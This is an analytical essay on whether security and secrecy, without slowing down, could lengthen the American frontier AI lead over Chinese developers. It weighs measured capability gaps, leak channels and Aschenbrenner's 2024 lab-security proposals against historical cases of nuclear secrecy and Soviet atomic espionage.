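# Lengthening a Frontier AI Lead Through Security and Secrecy Instead of Slowing Down

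## What a lead is and how it leaks

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given date. A handful of American companies build them, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A second group follows some months behind, and most of its members are Chinese, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI). Developers train a model by running huge amounts of data through specialised chips, which produces a file of numbers called the model's weights. Anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model. The American leaders keep their weights private and sell access over the internet, while most of the Chinese companies release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Compute is the computing power used to train and run models.

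A lead is the distance between the developer in front and the one behind. People in the field usually state it in months because the leader might want to use that time for safety. Developers need time to test a new model for dangerous abilities and find ways to keep it under human control, and outsiders need time to prepare, for instance by repairing software before models that can break into it become common. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help develop the means to pace AI development, meaning to deliberately limit its speed.

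The standard objection to slowing down is that a rival will use the pause to catch up. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers and publishes on AI risk, quotes David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, who put the American lead over China at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". A leader that accepts this can slow down anyway and use up its lead, or it can try to lengthen the lead first and slow down later. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommended lengthening the lead first. It argued that with a longer lead, American companies could move compute from automated AI research to safety research without falling behind. Its plan combines export controls, which limit who may buy chips, with security and secrecy, which are meant to keep what the leader already has out of rivals' hands.

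### Two gaps

A lead can be measured in months in two ways. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader had the follower's current capability, and the forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current capability. If L(t) is the leader's capability at time t and F(t) is the follower's, the backward-looking gap is the number B for which L(t − B) = F(t), and the forward-looking gap is the number W for which F(t + W) = L(t). B can be calculated from release dates and test scores, but W has to be forecast because it depends on the follower's future progress.

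The backward-looking gap (how long ago the leader was where the follower is now) and the forward-looking gap (how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level) are equal when both move at the same steady pace. Suppose the leader is at 106 on some index, the follower is at 100, and both gain one point a month. The leader was at 100 six months ago, and the follower will reach 106 in six months. If the leader now doubles its pace to two points a month while the follower continues at one, then six months later the leader is at 118 and the follower is at 106. The backward-looking gap is still six months, because the leader passed 106 six months earlier, but the follower now needs twelve months to reach 118. If both had instead doubled their pace on the same day, the backward-looking gap on that day would still have been six months, but the follower would have needed only three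 months to gain the missing six points.

Something like the first case may have happened in 2026. On 16 July Moonshot announced Kimi K3, then the strongest Chinese model. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) placed it between two OpenAI models that were 4.4 and 5.3 months old. Anthropic had announced a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April. The analyst extended the trend line of Chinese models and projected that they would reach Mythos Preview's estimated score in March 2027, eleven months after its announcement. The trends of the two fastest Chinese companies gave a little under nine months. These forecasts rest on straight lines through a few points, and the margin of error on the eleven months runs from about nine to fourteen.

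For a leader considering standing still, the forward-looking gap is the relevant one. That figure is right only if the follower keeps its pace when the leader stops, which is doubtful if some of that pace comes from the leader. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares the Chinese companies to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind today but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow in this way.

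### What leaks

Weights are the most complete thing a rival can steal, because a thief with the chips to run them has the leader's model at once. The gap then shrinks to the age of the stolen model. IFP judges that well-resourced state attackers can already steal weights and that AI companies cannot currently prevent it. RAND, an American research organisation, grades protection on a scale from SL1 to SL5, with the upper levels intended for attackers of that kind.

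Algorithmic insights are the methods and know-how that let a developer build a better model from the same compute. A good method stays useful longer than a stolen model because it improves every model its new owner trains, but the benefit takes longer to arrive. Anson Ho of the research institute Epoch AI points out in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that a company that understood a rival's method on the day of release would still need a training run of perhaps three months, during which the rival would move on. He also notes that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu, use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, so whatever they learn from others has not spared them their own trial and error.

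Distillation is training a model on another model's outputs. A rival can use it to get an imitation of the leader's model, but not the model itself, and it works only on models that the leader lets people use.

Knowledge also spreads lawfully in many ways that no security measure stops. Companies publish research. OpenAI described the design and training of GPT-3 in detail in 2020, as IFP notes, and Google published its measurements of how performance grows with compute and data in 2022, though companies have since disclosed much less. Researchers take their experience with them when they change employers. They also gossip, and ChinaTalk lists house parties in San Francisco as one channel. Competitors learn from a released product that a capability is possible. Ho calls this the "four minute mile" effect, after the running record that others soon matched once one man had broken it. In one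 of his examples, a small academic team with little public information nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. In another, several companies released similar models within months of OpenAI's o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, and some used several times less training compute.

Ho doubts that such spillovers can make up for a tenfold difference in compute, partly because frontier companies also learn from open-weight developers' papers. DeepSeek, for example, has published valuable methods. A leader can hide its own work and still learn from other developers' papers, but only while the others keep publishing.

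### The measured gaps

Most measurements use one of two indexes. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) into one scale, on which GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. It gives more weight to points on hard tests by estimating each benchmark's difficulty and how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, is a weighted average with a maximum of 100. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking ability with its own tasks, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported the results in July 2026. Later figures come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which keeps a running list of findings. All the gaps below are backward-looking, meaning they measure how much earlier the leading models reached a level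 that trailing models have since matched.

| Source | Date or period | Comparison | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Jan 2023 – Oct 2025 | Open against closed models, Epoch's index | 3 on average |
| Epoch AI | Jan – May 2026 | The same | 4 on average |
| AISI | Models of Jan – Sept 2025 | Open against closed models, hacking tasks | 6–10 |
| AISI | July 2026 | The same | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Open against closed models, hacking index | 6–7 |
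| Epoch AI | Since 2023 | Chinese against US models, Epoch's index | 7 on average, range 4–14 |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 against US models, Epoch's index | 4.4–5.3 |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 against US models, Artificial Analysis index | about 1.5 |
| IFP | August 2026 | Chinese and open models against the frontier | about 8 |
| 80,000 Hours | December 2026 | Chinese against US models, dozens of tests | about 6.5 |

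Some of the spread in these estimates comes from the rule for deciding when an open model has matched a closed one. For its May figure, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day of the period and looked for the latest date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. It randomly resampled its benchmark data many times and counted a match if the open model came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the samples. This rule favours the open model. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's own score to be higher, the lag rose from four months to six. The average gap of 8 points also suggests a longer lag. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points correspond to about seven months.

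The measured gap also depends on the day of measurement. Between releases, the follower's best score stays the same, so the backward-looking gap grows by a day every day until the follower's next model comes out and the gap drops. AISI and scaling01 compared a new model with the older ones it equaled, so they measured the gap near its smallest. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) does the same with the Artificial Analysis index, counting the time from when any closed model first reached the open model's score to the open model's release. By that count, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind in June, when it scored 51 and the best closed model scored 60. Epoch's daily averages do not have this bias.

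The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. On 70 short tasks that each test a particular hacking skill, AISI found GLM-5.2 level with closed models four months older. On a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations, and it cannot tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going. Agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58 per cent of the Artificial Analysis index, and scaling01 says these are easy for developers to train towards. Kimi K3 looks much closer to the leading models on that index than on Epoch's. Developers can also train on public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones and found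 that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two.

Reports that the gap between American and Chinese AI has vanished usually measure it in test scores rather than months. According to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026), Stanford University's AI Index found that the gap had "effectively closed", with the best American model 2.7 per cent ahead in March. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned newspaper China Daily, gave a gap of around 3 per cent in October. The number of months a score gap represents depends on how fast scores on that test rise, and near the top of a bounded scale a few points can take a long time to gain.

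All of these figures count from public release, so they leave out part of the lead. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, and a company may keep its best model to itself for longer. Six to eight months is a fair estimate of the American lead over China in the second half of 2026, and it is more likely too low than too high.

The lead may be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested in late November that it could reach nine months. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, which relies on unnamed sources, reports that Z.ai's next flagship is late, partly because American safeguards against distillation have improved. It also reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months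 to twelve or more if it loses all access to chips overseas. A US rule of 19 November restricts that access. Because the chip rule and the better safeguards arrived at about the same time, a wider gap in 2027 would be weak evidence of how much the safeguards alone had contributed.

### One American firm against another

The six to eight months is the gap between two countries' best models, and no single company holds that lead. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, stayed at the top of Epoch's index longer than any other model, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Recent leaders have lasted weeks or a few months. In the scores Epoch AI published in May, first place passed between Google and OpenAI three times in under four months. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 in November 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro passed it in December with 154.2. Google led again in February with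 156.6, and OpenAI in March with 157.7. These differences are well within the index's margins of error, so much of the time it is unclear which company leads.

An American company that stopped for two months would therefore probably lose its place to another American company long before a Chinese one caught up. Better security against foreign spies would not prevent this, because the company's nearest rivals hire from the same pool of researchers and can study its products the day they come out. A limit on all American developers at once could use the longer lead over China. ChinaTalk means this kind of limit when it argues that the United States could regulate without an agreement with Beijing.

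## The 2024 proposal to lock down the laboratories

IFP's plan to lengthen the lead first and use it afterwards has a forerunner in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He argued that the American AI companies were giving their lead away. Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI dismissed him that spring, by his own account after he had sent its board a memo about security (*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, 2026). By August he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund that bet on his thesis. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) gave that as one reason to examine his assumptions closely.

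### From secrets to months

Aschenbrenner's argument in *Situational Awareness* starts from a forecast. He estimated that growth in compute and better algorithms each contribute about half an order of magnitude a year, roughly a threefold gain from each and a tenfold gain combined. On that trend, he thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do people's intellectual work, was "strikingly plausible" by 2027. Because such systems could do AI research themselves, he expected progress to speed up so sharply that superintelligence, far beyond human ability, would soon follow. He argued that whoever had it first would hold a decisive military advantage.

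Aschenbrenner thought a rival could steal two things, model weights and algorithmic secrets. He considered the theft of weights a minor concern in 2024, since a stolen GPT-4 would have done little for China. It would matter enormously once a model could automate AI research, because a thief could then use the model to speed up its own research and wipe out the American lead, even from far behind. He wanted work on protecting weights to begin at once only because he thought it would take years.

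Aschenbrenner argued that algorithmic secrets needed protection immediately. He expected several orders of magnitude of algorithmic gains before AGI and thought American companies would be years ahead by default, so secrets that were protected "could easily be worth 10x-100x compute". By comparison, he estimated that export controls raised the cost of compute for Chinese companies perhaps threefold. He also argued that developers were running out of text to train on, and that whoever found a way past that limit would have an advantage that extra chips could not replace.

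He then argued that protecting secrets would provide time for safety work. He wrote that a lead of one to two years would give the United States a reasonable margin to make superintelligence safe, while a lead of one to two months would give it none. In another essay, he described how a leader could "cash in" part of a long lead. It might delay by six months in the middle of the acceleration to do more alignment research (work on making AI systems do what their developers intend), or give that research a large share of its compute. He did not expect a treaty to provide the same margin, because each side in a close race would be too tempted to break it.

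He does not show how to convert a compute advantage into months of lead, but the conversion can be calculated from his own rates. If a follower gains one order of magnitude a year, a tenfold advantage is worth one year and a hundredfold advantage two. A lead of one to two months corresponds to an advantage of only 20 to 50 per cent. His figures are therefore consistent if progress continues at its 2024 pace. If automated research made both sides ten times faster, a tenfold advantage would last about five weeks, too short for a six-month pause. The pause he has in mind is possible only while the follower has no automated researchers, which is why he worried most about the theft of weights at that moment.

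He also compares only the two extremes. The present American lead of six to eight months lies between them, and a six-month pause would use up most or all of it.

### The measures and their price

Aschenbrenner proposed two rounds of measures. Companies could take the first on their own by copying secretive trading firms, which protect methods that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. He wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets at the AI companies, but perhaps a few dozen at each company needed the details of any one breakthrough. The companies could vet those few, separate them from other teams and monitor them closely.

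The second round of measures is meant to protect against a China that has made stealing AGI its first priority. Models would be kept in data centres cut off from outside networks and guarded like the most secure military bases. This would include the much larger data centres that run models after training. Researchers would need security clearances and would work in the sealed rooms that governments use for classified material. They would take regular integrity tests and have less freedom to leave their jobs. No one could run code without the approval of several people, and the National Security Agency or a similar body would keep trying to break in. He thought this would be impossible without the government. An unnamed security expert told him that even with a private crash effort, China could probably still steal the weights. He referred readers to RAND for the details.

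These measures slow research down. Aschenbrenner replied that it is better to keep 90 per cent of the speed of American algorithmic progress as a national edge than to keep none of it because everything is stolen at once. That compares perfect protection with total theft, and simple arithmetic covers the cases in between.

He puts algorithmic progress at half an order of magnitude a year. Let *p* be the share of that progress that reaches the rival and that the rival would not have made by itself, and let *q* be the same share once the security measures are in place. Without the measures, the leader's edge grows by 0.5 × (1 − *p*) orders of magnitude a year. If the measures slow the leader's progress by 10 per cent, its edge grows by 0.5 × 0.9 × (1 − *q*). The measures therefore add to the lead when 0.9 × (1 − *q*) is greater than 1 − *p*.

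| Share leaking without security | Edge gained per year without security | With security that stops every leak | With security that stops half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 10% | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 5% | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.44 |

(Edges are in orders of magnitude of effective compute.)

If the measures slow research by 10 per cent and stop every leak, they lengthen the lead only if more than 10 per cent of the progress was leaking. If they stop half the leaks, the threshold is about 18 per cent. At the near-total leakage that Aschenbrenner believed in, even clumsy measures would easily lengthen the lead. The result depends more on the size of the slowdown, for which he gives no evidence. Moving all research staff into sealed rooms and keeping teams apart could well slow them by more than a tenth. If it slowed them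 by 30 per cent and stopped half the leaks, leakage would have to exceed 46 per cent for the measures to help. Nobody has measured the leakage either, and the lawful channels would stay at least partly open.

The trade-off looks worse for a single company. A year at 90 per cent speed puts it a little over a month behind its American competitors, and leads among those companies often last no longer than that. Aschenbrenner calls this a tragedy of the commons, since every company would have to accept the friction of tighter security together. He adds that tightening security gradually would hurt less than the crackdown he thought the government would otherwise impose in the middle of a crisis.

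He also leaves out a benefit of friction. At 90 per cent speed, a capability three years away arrives after 40 months instead of 36. Those four months help anyone who wants time for safety work, provided the rival does not use them to catch up.

### The predicted leak

Aschenbrenner warned that within 12 to 24 months, by June 2026 at the latest, the United States would leak the key breakthroughs for AGI to the Chinese state, and that the damage would be irreversible.

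The breakthrough he expected, models that spend far more computation on working out an answer, arrived within months with o1. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, seven months after the essays. According to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, R1 showed how algorithms spread through papers and reverse engineering. If that is right, the method reached China earlier than he had forecast, by a route that guards and clearances do not block.

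It is unknown whether spies also played a part. A commenter on Jamie Harris's *How did Leopold do?* (2026), an evaluation that the AI model Claude largely carried out, said that China had made no state-sponsored cyberattack to steal weights or algorithmic secrets, perhaps because distillation was cheaper. Another reader doubted that evidence of espionage would have surfaced by now. Successful spies leave few public traces, so the lack of public evidence is only a weak sign that no spying took place. In 2024 Aschenbrenner could already cite one theft, by a Google employee who pasted code into a note-taking program, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to his own account. By Aschenbrenner's account, the employee was caught only because of later blunders, such as founding companies in China.

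R1 also bears on the objection that stolen methods are useless without tacit knowledge, the skill people gain only by doing the work. Aschenbrenner answered that Chinese companies already had the skill to run large training runs and lacked only the recipes, which someone could pass on in a one-hour call. He was right about the skill, but a company that capable can also work out many recipes from hints, and the better it is at this, the less it gains from stealing them.

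Aschenbrenner's forecast for open models is harder to score. He expected them to fall well behind the closed frontier unless American companies leaked their secrets. A two-year scorecard on the Effective Altruism Forum, also titled *Situational Awareness* (2026), lists this forecast as his clearest miss, and by Epoch AI's averages open models are still only three to four months behind. But the small gap could mean either that the secrets leaked or that they were never worth a hundredfold advantage. Telling which is true would require evidence of how particular methods reached China.

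How urgent the plan is depends on when AGI arrives. Kannegieter argued that with ten more years, there would be time for safety research and for building trust between governments. Emergency measures such as nationalising the companies or shutting out foreign researchers would then be unnecessary and could stifle the research that safety needs. He based his doubts that AGI would arrive by 2027 largely on the failures of 2024 models, and that part of his case has aged badly. When Aschenbrenner wrote, the best score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, was about 60 per cent. It had reached 94.3 per cent by May 2026, according to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*. The US government had still not taken over the laboratories by then. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that the plan's framing makes a dangerous race more likely.

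### Fermi's graphite

In his essay on security, Aschenbrenner argues that one result withheld in 1940 decided the race for the atomic bomb. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many of them. The main candidates were heavy water, which was very scarce, and graphite, a form of carbon. At Columbia University, Enrico Fermi measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons and found that graphite looked usable. His colleague Leo Szilard urged him to keep the result secret, and Fermi lost his temper but eventually agreed. Early in 1941, Walther Bothe in Heidelberg made a similar measurement and concluded that graphite absorbed too much. Aschenbrenner, citing Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, says that the Germans had no American figure to correct Bothe's error and so chose heavy water, "a decisive wrong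 path that ultimately doomed the German nuclear weapons effort".

Some of the evidence supports him. Park, Herzele and Koeth reject the story, but their paper, *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024), reprints the main German documents. Bothe put carbon's absorption (a measure of how likely a nucleus is to capture a passing neutron) at 7.5 millibarns, while Fermi had found 3.0. German Army Ordnance, which ran the uranium research, reported in February 1942 that a carbon reactor was impossible at Bothe's value. Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading theorist, blamed Bothe's experiment in a 1967 interview. After the war, a former director of the Siemens works that had made the graphite wrote to Heisenberg that his staff could have supplied a purer grade at any time if anyone had asked. Rhodes said only that the measurement "may have diverted" the German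 programme.

The same documents contain most of the evidence against the story. Heisenberg had already calculated a figure of 3 millibarns in 1939, which disagreed with Bothe's. Bothe suspected impurities, so he burned a sample of the graphite and tested the ash, which absorbed too few neutrons to explain the difference. Burning had driven off much of the boron, a strong neutron absorber, by a process that scientists did not fully understand until the 1950s. In April 1941 Wilhelm Hanle in Göttingen reported boron in the Siemens graphite and said it might account for the whole discrepancy. Army Ordnance knew about the boron when it wrote its 1942 report. It accepted that carbon's true absorption was probably lower, but considered purer carbon practically impossible to make.

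Park and colleagues think this was correct in wartime Germany. By their calculation, the Siemens graphite absorbed almost twice as many neutrons as the graphite in the first American reactor. The American graphite was made from an exceptionally pure petroleum coke that a Pennsylvania oil company happened to produce. Siemens had used American petroleum coke until imports stopped in January 1940, and then had to use coke made from coal. Heating the graphite more strongly, which is probably what the Siemens director had in mind, removes most minerals but not boron. Fermi's figure was also too low, and a repeat measurement in 1942 gave 4.9. Park and colleagues date Fermi's measurement to April 1940, while Aschenbrenner dates it to the autumn.

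Only a modest part of the older account remains. In March 1942, when Hanle described a way to remove the boron, he added that the work was worth doing only if carbon was still under consideration. Publication of an American result might have kept carbon under consideration for longer, but it could not have provided the coke.

The choice of moderator may not have mattered much. The historian Mark Walker, who studied the roughly 400 secret German reports, attributes the outcome to priorities. A new weapon was not urgent while Germany seemed to be winning, and when the war turned in early 1942 the Army kept only work that would produce results soon. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) disputes Walker's view that the scientists did as much as they could, but agrees that the state never began a large bomb programme. It calls heavy water the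 right choice but dates that choice inconsistently, placing it in May 1940 while also basing it on Bothe's measurement of January 1941.

Popp and colleagues also describe a secret that did get out. In June 1940 two American physicists, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, published a paper from which German scientists learned that uranium in a reactor would turn into a long-lived new element, later called plutonium, which looked like a possible bomb material. Using it would avoid the hardest step in building a uranium bomb, separating the rare isotope. German Army Ordnance praised the prospect in its 1942 report, but by then nobody in the project had worked on it. Chinese AI companies already run large training programmes, so a leaked method would be far more useful to them than the plutonium paper was to the Germans.

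## The atomic and hydrogen bombs, 1945 to 1955

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and its lead lasted 49 months, until the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. Historians know this attempt to protect a weapons lead better than any other, because Soviet participants began to talk in the late 1980s and Russian archives opened soon afterwards. It is still hard to say how much of the 49 months came from secrecy, because the United States was also buying up the world's uranium, a measure more like today's export controls on chips.

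### The forecasts

While the monopoly lasted, American officials repeatedly tried to predict the forward-looking gap, the time the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project (the wartime programme that built the American bombs), gave three different estimates in three months of 1945. The table combines forecasts from historian Michael Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, former CIA historian Donald Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005), and Time's *Science* page.

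| Forecaster | Date | Predicted date of the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Groves, to the War Department | September 1945 | About 1955 |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | About 1951 |
| Groves, to the Senate | November 1945 | 1960–1965 |
| Arthur Vandenberg, senator | December 1945 | About 1947 |
| Irving Langmuir, chemist | About 1946 | About 1949 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | About 1951 |
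| CIA | October 1946 | 1950–1953 |
| CIA | December 1947 | 1953 or later, almost certainly not before 1951 |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | May 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, perhaps 1970 |
| British Joint Intelligence Committee | July 1948 | January 1951 |
| CIA | July 1948 and 24 August 1949 | Most probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |

The forecast by Langmuir, who had visited the Soviet Union the summer before, came closest. The CIA's forecasts became more precise but less accurate over time. On 24 August 1949, its analysts still expected the American monopoly to last nearly four more years, but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb five days later. William Burr reports in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* that about three weeks after the test, the analysts again gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb. President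 Truman announced the Soviet explosion three days after that.

Gordin noticed that people with more access to American secrets generally expected a longer monopoly. Groves knew, as most other forecasters did not, that an Anglo-American purchasing body under his direction held 97 per cent of the world's known uranium. He was also an engineer who thought the real secret lay in the industry behind the bomb, and executives from his contractors encouraged this view. A Union Carbide executive estimated, according to War on the Rocks, that the Soviets would need at least ten years to build a plant like the one that enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, but they had highly enriched uranium by 1951.

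Groves had identified the right obstacles. Gordin writes that the uranium shortage and the ruined state of heavy industry slowed the Soviet programme more than anything else. But Groves judged what the Soviet economy could manage under normal conditions, and did not foresee how much Stalin would take from a starving population to get the bomb.

The CIA had evidence that could have corrected its forecast. In January 1947 an informant at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of distilled calcium a month. American producers made three to five tons a year. The only large-scale use for calcium that pure was extracting uranium metal from ore, and this much could yield up to 60 tons of metal a month. The analysts believed prewar geological surveys, which implied that the Soviet Union had far too little ore for that.

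On 1 June 1947 the analysts also worked out a worst case. They assumed that the Soviets had at best one small reactor running, the stage the Americans had reached in December 1942. The Americans tested a bomb 31 months after that, so the earliest possible date for a Soviet test was January 1950. The first Soviet reactor had in fact started in December 1946. Counting 31 months from then gives July 1949, little more than a month before the actual Soviet test.

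### What the spies and the Smyth Report supplied

Soviet agents obtained the first important document in the autumn of 1941. John Cairncross, a British civil servant, passed on a summary of the MAUD report, in which British physicists concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible. The historian David Holloway says in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the Soviet police and intelligence services, suspected a trick. The German army was also advancing on Moscow, and nobody acted on the report for about a year. Stalin then approved a small research project led by the physicist Igor Kurchatov.

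According to Toby Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), a Soviet spy, probably Klaus Fuchs, reported in March 1943 that a reactor could run on ordinary uranium and would produce plutonium, which could be used in a bomb. The McMillan and Abelson paper that pointed German scientists towards plutonium had been public since 1940, but Soviet scientists noticed it only after the spies told them what to look for. By one Soviet count, the stolen papers eventually came to about 10,000 typewritten pages.

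The Manhattan Project designed the bomb at its Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old American physicist there, gave the Soviets a description of the plutonium bomb in October 1944. Fuchs, a German refugee who had come with the British team, gave them a much more detailed one in 1945. Groves's security staff read the laboratory's mail and listened to its telephone calls but caught no spies there, as Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, points out in *Why spy?* (2015).

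Fuchs's most useful information may have been about how often plutonium atoms split by themselves. The simplest kind of atomic bomb fires one piece of material into another, which works for enriched uranium. In plutonium from a reactor, so many atoms split by themselves that the chain reaction starts before the two pieces have come together. Implosion solves this problem by using explosives on all sides to squeeze a ball of plutonium very quickly. Soviet physicists had no plutonium to measure, and Holloway says the problem was completely new to them. Their first bomb copied the American implosion design. Yulii Khariton, the chief designer, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov copied it because they were under pressure to be quick.

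The United States also published a great deal. Groves expected scientists to talk once they went home, so he commissioned an official account to make clear what they could discuss. The Smyth Report appeared on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. It covered uranium enrichment, reactors and plutonium production, but left out implosion. Ord thinks it would have helped most countries greatly but was of little use to the Soviets, who already knew much of it and used it mainly to check what their spies had sent.

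One deletion helped them more. The first printing contained a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which by-products of the reaction absorb neutrons and can shut a reactor down, but the second printing omitted it. Soviet readers compared the two sentence by sentence and realized from the omission that the problem was important. When leading physicists stopped publishing in 1940, the Soviets had similarly guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb.

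Once the Americans had used the bomb, they could not hide that it worked. Holloway estimates that the Soviet project employed at most about a thousand people before Hiroshima, and in May 1945 Kurchatov and Beria were asking for another 400. Stalin made the bomb the state's highest priority on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima. By 1951 the programme had more than 600,000 workers. Stalin had known about the American project for years, so the bomb's use, not a leak, made him commit the resources.

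### What held the Soviet programme back

In August 1945 the Soviet leaders did not know where they would get enough uranium. They had hardly looked for it at home, and the mine they knew of in Czechoslovakia was small. A Soviet search party in Germany had found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in the town of Neustadt. Khariton said that, according to Kurchatov, this find brought the first reactor forward by a year. American troops had removed another 1,000 tons from an area that was about to pass to the Soviets. In 1946 Soviet prospectors found large deposits in the Erzgebirge mountains of eastern Germany, which supplied most of the early programme's uranium.

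Even with the American design, the Soviet programme ran late. Kurchatov had first promised a bomb for 1947. Engineers had to close the first plutonium production reactor for a year, and uranium enrichment failed for so long that the first bomb could not be a uranium one. The Soviets took 32 months from the start of their first reactor to their first test, one month more than the Americans had taken without a design to copy. This fits Wellerstein's view that making the nuclear material is the bulk of the task. He writes that the Soviets had to work out most of that for themselves, although they had some stolen information about it.

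### How much time espionage saved

Most estimates are that espionage saved the Soviet bomb programme one to two years. Ord calls this the common range and traces the upper end to Richard Rhodes, who reasoned that the Soviets learned of the plutonium route in March 1943 instead of August 1945. Georgy Flerov, a physicist in the programme, told an interviewer that the spies had saved "maybe one or two years at most" (Salon, *The Spy Who Changed Everything*, 2017). A summary of Holloway's book by the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) gives a vaguer estimate of months or even years. For Fuchs alone, History Today's *Catching Fuchs* reports a recent estimate of six months to two years.

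The witnesses had reasons to overstate or understate how much the intelligence helped. In the 1990s former intelligence officers claimed that their material had made the Soviet bomb possible. The scientists were furious and published records of their own work. They agreed that the intelligence had kept them from following false trails, but said it had left them many questions to answer. Wellerstein thinks nobody can reliably estimate the time saved, because the Soviets repeated all the work themselves.

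The case for two years looks weak. Between March 1943 and August 1945 the Soviets had too few people to gain much from knowing the plutonium route early. Ord estimates that the project had about 20 scientists in 1943. The Smyth Report made the route public in August 1945, and the supply of uranium then limited Soviet progress until the reactor started.

The case that espionage saved the Soviet Union about one year is stronger. Without Fuchs, Soviet scientists would have discovered the spontaneous fission in reactor-made plutonium only after their own reactor had produced some. They would then have had to develop implosion before they could use the plutonium in a bomb. Copying also let them skip the choice between competing designs. But problems with uranium and the reactor would have overlapped with some of that delay, so even one year is an inference.

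If spies saved the Soviets one to two years, perfect security would have stretched the 49-month lead to between 61 and 73 months. Spying would then have shortened the potential lead by a fifth to a third. The uranium from Neustadt may also have saved the Soviets about a year.

Groves and the atomic scientists disagreed about what secrecy was for. Many of the scientists argued that the only real secret was that a bomb could be built, and that Hiroshima had disclosed it. Wellerstein explains that generals such as Groves wanted to make the bomb slower and more expensive for other countries to build, since rivals would have to rediscover the many tricks and practical skills behind it. They did not expect to keep it from other countries forever. American secrecy probably did delay the Soviet bomb, which supports the generals' limited aim, but the delay was much shorter than Groves had forecast.

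Ord estimates that key ideas leaked from the British and American programmes between two months and two years after someone had them, despite wartime security. He expects similar leaks from an AI developer as secure as Los Alamos, which would leave it almost no lead to use for safety at the end. He therefore wants safety research done alongside the work on capabilities. The atomic bomb is a partial exception to his argument, because the Soviets had the main ideas early and still needed four years.

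### The hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to set off fusion, the joining of light atoms, and can be hundreds of times more powerful. The United States tested a large one, known as Mike, on 1 November 1952, releasing as much energy as ten million tons of TNT (10 megatons). In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a bomb of about 0.4 megatons that used some fusion, and in November 1955 it tested a 1.6-megaton bomb of the modern type. The American lead is better measured as three years than as nine months, because the 1953 bomb got most of its energy from fission and its design could not be scaled up indefinitely.

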